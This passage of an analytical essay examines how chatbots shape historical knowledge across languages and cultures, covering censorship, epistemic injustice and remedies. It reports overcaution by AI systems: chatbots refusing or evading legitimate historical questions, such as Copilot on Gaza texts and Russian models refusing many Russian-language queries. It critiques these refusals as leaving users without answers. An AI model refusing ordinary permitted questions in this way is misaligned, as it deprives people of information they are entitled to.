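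There is also evidence that chatbots spread historical knowledge more equally. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans remembered more facts after reading ChatGPT's summaries than after reading an expert blog post or Wikipedia. Readers benefited regardless of race, income, education or computer skills, even when the summary had a political slant. In the first of the two experiments, though, the researchers had told ChatGPT which facts the test would cover. Both experiments used American events and English, where models perform best. A Khmer speaker who often gets wrong answers would not benefit in the same way, and clear writing might only help them remember the mistakes.

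### Who can correct an account

A reader who finds a mistake in Wikipedia can edit the page, see who wrote the sentence and argue with them. When a chatbot makes a mistake, only the developer can change the model for everyone, and the next user may get the same mistake in different words.

Developers respond to some complaints much faster than to others. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within weeks, and the American president later cited similar mistakes in an executive order. Māori historians have no comparable influence over OpenAI. Open weights help a little, since they allowed a company in San Francisco to retrain DeepSeek's R1 to discuss Tiananmen. But the company decided what the corrected answers would be without involving the families of those killed.

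People also can't complain about a problem they haven't noticed. Chinese speakers abroad may never see the English answer. China Media Project warns of a "linguistically stratified information environment", in which people who ask in Chinese get filtered accounts wherever they live. Inside China, the Great Firewall blocks most of the sites where people could check those accounts.

El Touny sees the same imbalance in refusals by American companies, arguing that a refusal is an exercise of institutional power and that calling it a safety measure hides this. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect a company from liability for what its own model writes. Refusing is the easiest way to reduce that risk, but it leaves the user without an answer and with nobody to appeal to. El Touny asks what happens to people whose employer or country offers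 only Copilot, and adds that a vague refusal is harder on users who have lived under censorship.

This account describes a real imbalance between companies and users, and it applies even where no government is involved. It needs more evidence as an argument about cultures, because it relies on one incident and a few examples from an informal survey. El Touny could still read both texts about Gaza, and three competing chatbots summarized them. If all the large companies refused the same subjects, as image generators nearly did with the Holocaust in 2024, users would have no such alternative.

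### Epistemic injustice

The premises so far describe an imbalance, but calling it an injustice requires an account of who has been wronged. Scholars often take one from the British philosopher Miranda Fricker. In 2007 she used the term *epistemic injustice* for two kinds of wrong that people suffer as knowers, that is, in their ability to know things and to tell others about them.

In *testimonial injustice*, a listener believes a speaker less than the speaker deserves because of prejudice. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' reports of foul tap water until academics found dangerous levels of lead in it. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people can't understand an experience or explain it to others because their society has no concept for it. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) cites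 women in the 1960s who were sexually harassed at work before there was a term for it.

Kay and colleagues derive four forms for generative AI:

| Form | What goes wrong | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | The model repeats prejudices from its training text | ChatGPT agreed to write propaganda that presented camps for Uyghurs as vocational centers |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People deliberately use a model to discredit a group | Users of the forum 4chan made racist pictures with Microsoft's image generator |
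| Hermeneutical ignorance | The model lacks the cultural understanding to portray a group's experience | Midjourney gave people from many cultures and centuries the same broad American smile |
| Access injustice | Some groups get less or worse information because of who they are | Speakers of languages with little training text get different answers |

In Flint, officials committed testimonial injustice by giving residents too little credit. Chatbots add a second problem because users also give the machine too much credit, and may believe its fluent account over that of someone who was there.

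Access injustice matters most for historical questions, because it wrongs people who are trying to learn something. Developers put less work into some languages, whose speakers are often already poor or marginalized. Khmer is a good example. Kay and colleagues also apply the idea to the airstrike study, where it fits less well because Hebrew speakers, who belong to the stronger side in that conflict, more often got an answer denying that a strike had happened. Kay and colleagues reply, in effect, that the lower death tolls in Hebrew harm Palestinians too, because people use them to discredit critics of the attacks. That is a reasonable point about the consequences, but they attribute the low numbers to an attacker's interests and prejudice, when GPT-3.5 mostly just recalled small events badly.

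#### When a state silences its own citizens

Fricker's theory depends on prejudice against a person's identity, which makes Tiananmen a difficult case. Ding Zilin, a philosophy professor in Beijing whose teenage son was shot in 1989, helped found a group of bereaved parents. She belongs to the same ethnic majority as most of the officials who have kept her under surveillance. They have no special reason to doubt her word. If anything, they silence her because other people would believe her, which is almost the opposite of a credibility deficit.

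A defender of the theory could say that the state has created a new identity, the dissident, whom loyal citizens then distrust. This is partly right, but it describes a result of the censorship and doesn't explain it. A defender could also appeal to hermeneutical injustice, which seems closer, since people who have never heard of 1989 may find it harder to make sense of a later crackdown. But the parents know what to call the event and aren't allowed to say it in public.

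Access injustice covers some versions of the problem. A model that answers in English but evades in Chinese treats people differently according to their language, which is closely tied to identity. A filter that blocks the same question for everyone, as four of the Chinese services did, does not discriminate in this way. The treatment of the Uyghurs fits Fricker's theory much better because the state discredits the testimony of an ethnic and religious minority.

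It is probably better not to extend the theory to Tiananmen. A government that hides killings by its own army escapes responsibility for them and deprives citizens of knowledge they need to judge it. That is a serious wrong even if no one involved is prejudiced.

### Dependence on foreign models

Other critics start from countries instead of individuals. The most persuasive version of their claim doesn't depend on models giving false answers. A country without its own models imports another society's sense of which parts of the past matter, along with the translation and homework help it wanted. Teachers and journalists there use the model to write, their work goes online, and the next model is trained on it. After some years, the foreign emphasis looks like common knowledge. These critics consider "imperialism" an apt word because the influence runs in one direction and the people affected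 never agreed to it.

Celli and Samal call this risk "cultural hacking" and try to measure it in *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked three Chinese and three American models to act as historians and fill in a table about Iran, the United States, China, Russia and France at 50-year intervals from 1600 to 2000. For each state, the models chose codes for population, territory, social structure and the source of the elite's power, such as force or wealth. If culture shapes how a model describes history, two models from the same country should produce more similar tables than two models from different countries.

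They did so for only two of the four measures, elite power and territory, and by the researchers' account only among the largest models. On average, the Chinese models put more emphasis on force and the American ones on wealth. The comparison is seriously flawed as evidence of a cultural difference, because the largest "American" model, R1 1776, was Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1, which was itself the largest Chinese model. The two models' answers had a correlation of just 0.34 on elite power and 0.27 on territory. Retraining a model to discuss Tiananmen should hardly affect its estimates of France's historical size. Each model filled in the table only once, so random variation and mistakes are a likelier cause of the differences. Celli and Samal call the study preliminary, and it does little to answer the question, though it shows that the question is worth asking.

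Decolonial critics, who study how colonial hierarchies survived the end of colonial rule, make a similar charge against the United States. Kay and colleagues draw on the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak, who argued in 1988 that the *subaltern*, meaning people at the bottom of a colonial or social order, can't be heard because the elite speaks for them and controls the means of resistance. By this argument, removing censorship from chatbots is not enough. A Māori user may get an unfiltered answer about the 1860s that still follows the settlers' records, and may have to use the same company's model to object to it.

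In the pictures with the American smile, a time traveler takes selfies with Aztec warriors, Japanese fighters and other groups from the past, all beaming at the camera. The blogger who discussed them argued that such a smile is an American habit, and noted that Spanish conquerors and Aztecs grinned side by side. The pictures are weak evidence, because people usually smile in selfies, so the request itself explains some of the result. The study of New Zealand scenes is better evidence because its requests were open-ended. Critics of Spivak's argument object that it leaves no room for the people it describes to act. The Black feminist scholar Patricia Hill Collins, for example, described how Black women had built and passed on their own knowledge outside elite institutions.

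#### China's case for national control

The Chinese government also presents itself as resisting foreign domination. In 2015 Xi Jinping told an internet conference in Wuzhen that every country has the right to choose how to develop and regulate its own internet. In its 2023 proposal for global AI governance, the government opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

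This position has a serious argument behind it. Foreign powers took Chinese territory by force in the 19th century, and the US government has long funded broadcasters to reach Chinese audiences. A country that lets companies in California answer its children's questions about its history gives up some of the control over teaching that history that most states guard closely. In the 1970s, many newly independent countries complained at UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, that a few Western news agencies supplied most of the world's news. Their complaint was reasonable, and a country that depends on American chatbots today could make nearly the same one.

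But the argument supports a nation's right to tell its own history, and a government is only part of a nation. It gives China a good reason to build models and open its archives, but not to delete what Chinese witnesses wrote about events in Beijing. Arnaud Froger of Reporters Without Borders, quoted in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, calls the Chinese models a "state‑of‑the‑art instrument for tight control over information". The principle of noninterference is also hard to reconcile with models that defend Beijing's policies in answers about other countries, as Qwen did.

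### Whether the inequality is growing

To show that chatbots increase inequality between cultures, researchers would have to follow the same communities over several years and compare what they learn from chatbots with what they learned before. No published study seems to have done this. The available evidence is mixed. Qwen's image models gave official framing more often with each generation, and American models still favor Beijing more in Chinese than in English. But models have improved greatly in some languages. Microsoft reports that on questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100.

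Whether chatbots inform people better than older sources also depends on the place. A Cambodian student with few books may learn more with a flawed chatbot than without one. A student in Toronto who stops reading several newspapers and relies on one Chinese-language chatbot answer is probably less well informed. The argument that these failures reinforce unequal power is strongest for people whose language has little text or a censored press and who can't practically check the answers, and it is weak for English speakers with many sources. As a general claim about cultures, it is plausible but unproven.

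### Remedies and how well they work

Warnings have the best evidence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a model that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short notice that such models can sound confident, may present information selectively and may be instructed to persuade. The notice cut the change in views by about half, without significantly reducing people's trust in AI overall. Adding which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. A warning helps people resist an argument, but it can't supply a fact that the answer leaves out, and it may lose its effect after people have seen it many times.

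**Disclosure of refusals** would tell users that something is missing. El Touny prefers partial answers to outright refusals, and wants every unavoidable refusal to include a reason and, where possible, an alternative. The Oversight Board wants companies to name the country whose law influenced an answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users disliked bare refusals most, minded explained ones somewhat less, and were happiest with partial answers. The study measured how users felt about the chatbot, not what they learned. Its result is a little worrying for historical questions, because a company that follows its users' preferences could easily slip into soft censorship by giving partial answers that don't mention their gaps.

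Celli and Samal suggest that democratic societies build tools that show different models' answers side by side. These tools would have exposed many of the failures in this report, including Alice's refusals in English and Copilot's refusals on Gaza. They would not help where every model learned from the same incomplete archive, and nobody seems to have tested whether users would read more than the first answer.

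**Locally built models** appeal to governments that fear dependence. A national team can choose the sources, hire historians who know the language and answer to local critics. But evidence that such models leave people better informed about history is hard to find, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused far more questions in Russian than foreign models did. In the small test on the comfort women and other disputes, a model's home country also influenced its answers, so a local model may replace a foreign bias with a national one. The Korean exam scores suggest that foreign companies can fix their models' poor language skills without a local competitor, although an exam doesn't show whose account of the war a model gives.

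**Changing the archive** is the most fundamental remedy and takes the longest. Kay and colleagues want developers to work with the groups their models misrepresent, and want those groups to own and control the data about them. Lockwood argues that no archive is neutral, so developers should disclose whose knowledge a model contains and let people contest it. Kay and colleagues concede that this kind of participation is rare in the AI industry. Changing the archive also requires that someone has the records. New Zealand's museums and Māori communities hold pictures that a developer could add next year if both sides agreed on terms. Where Chinese censors erased records of local protests within hours, someone would first have to find witnesses.
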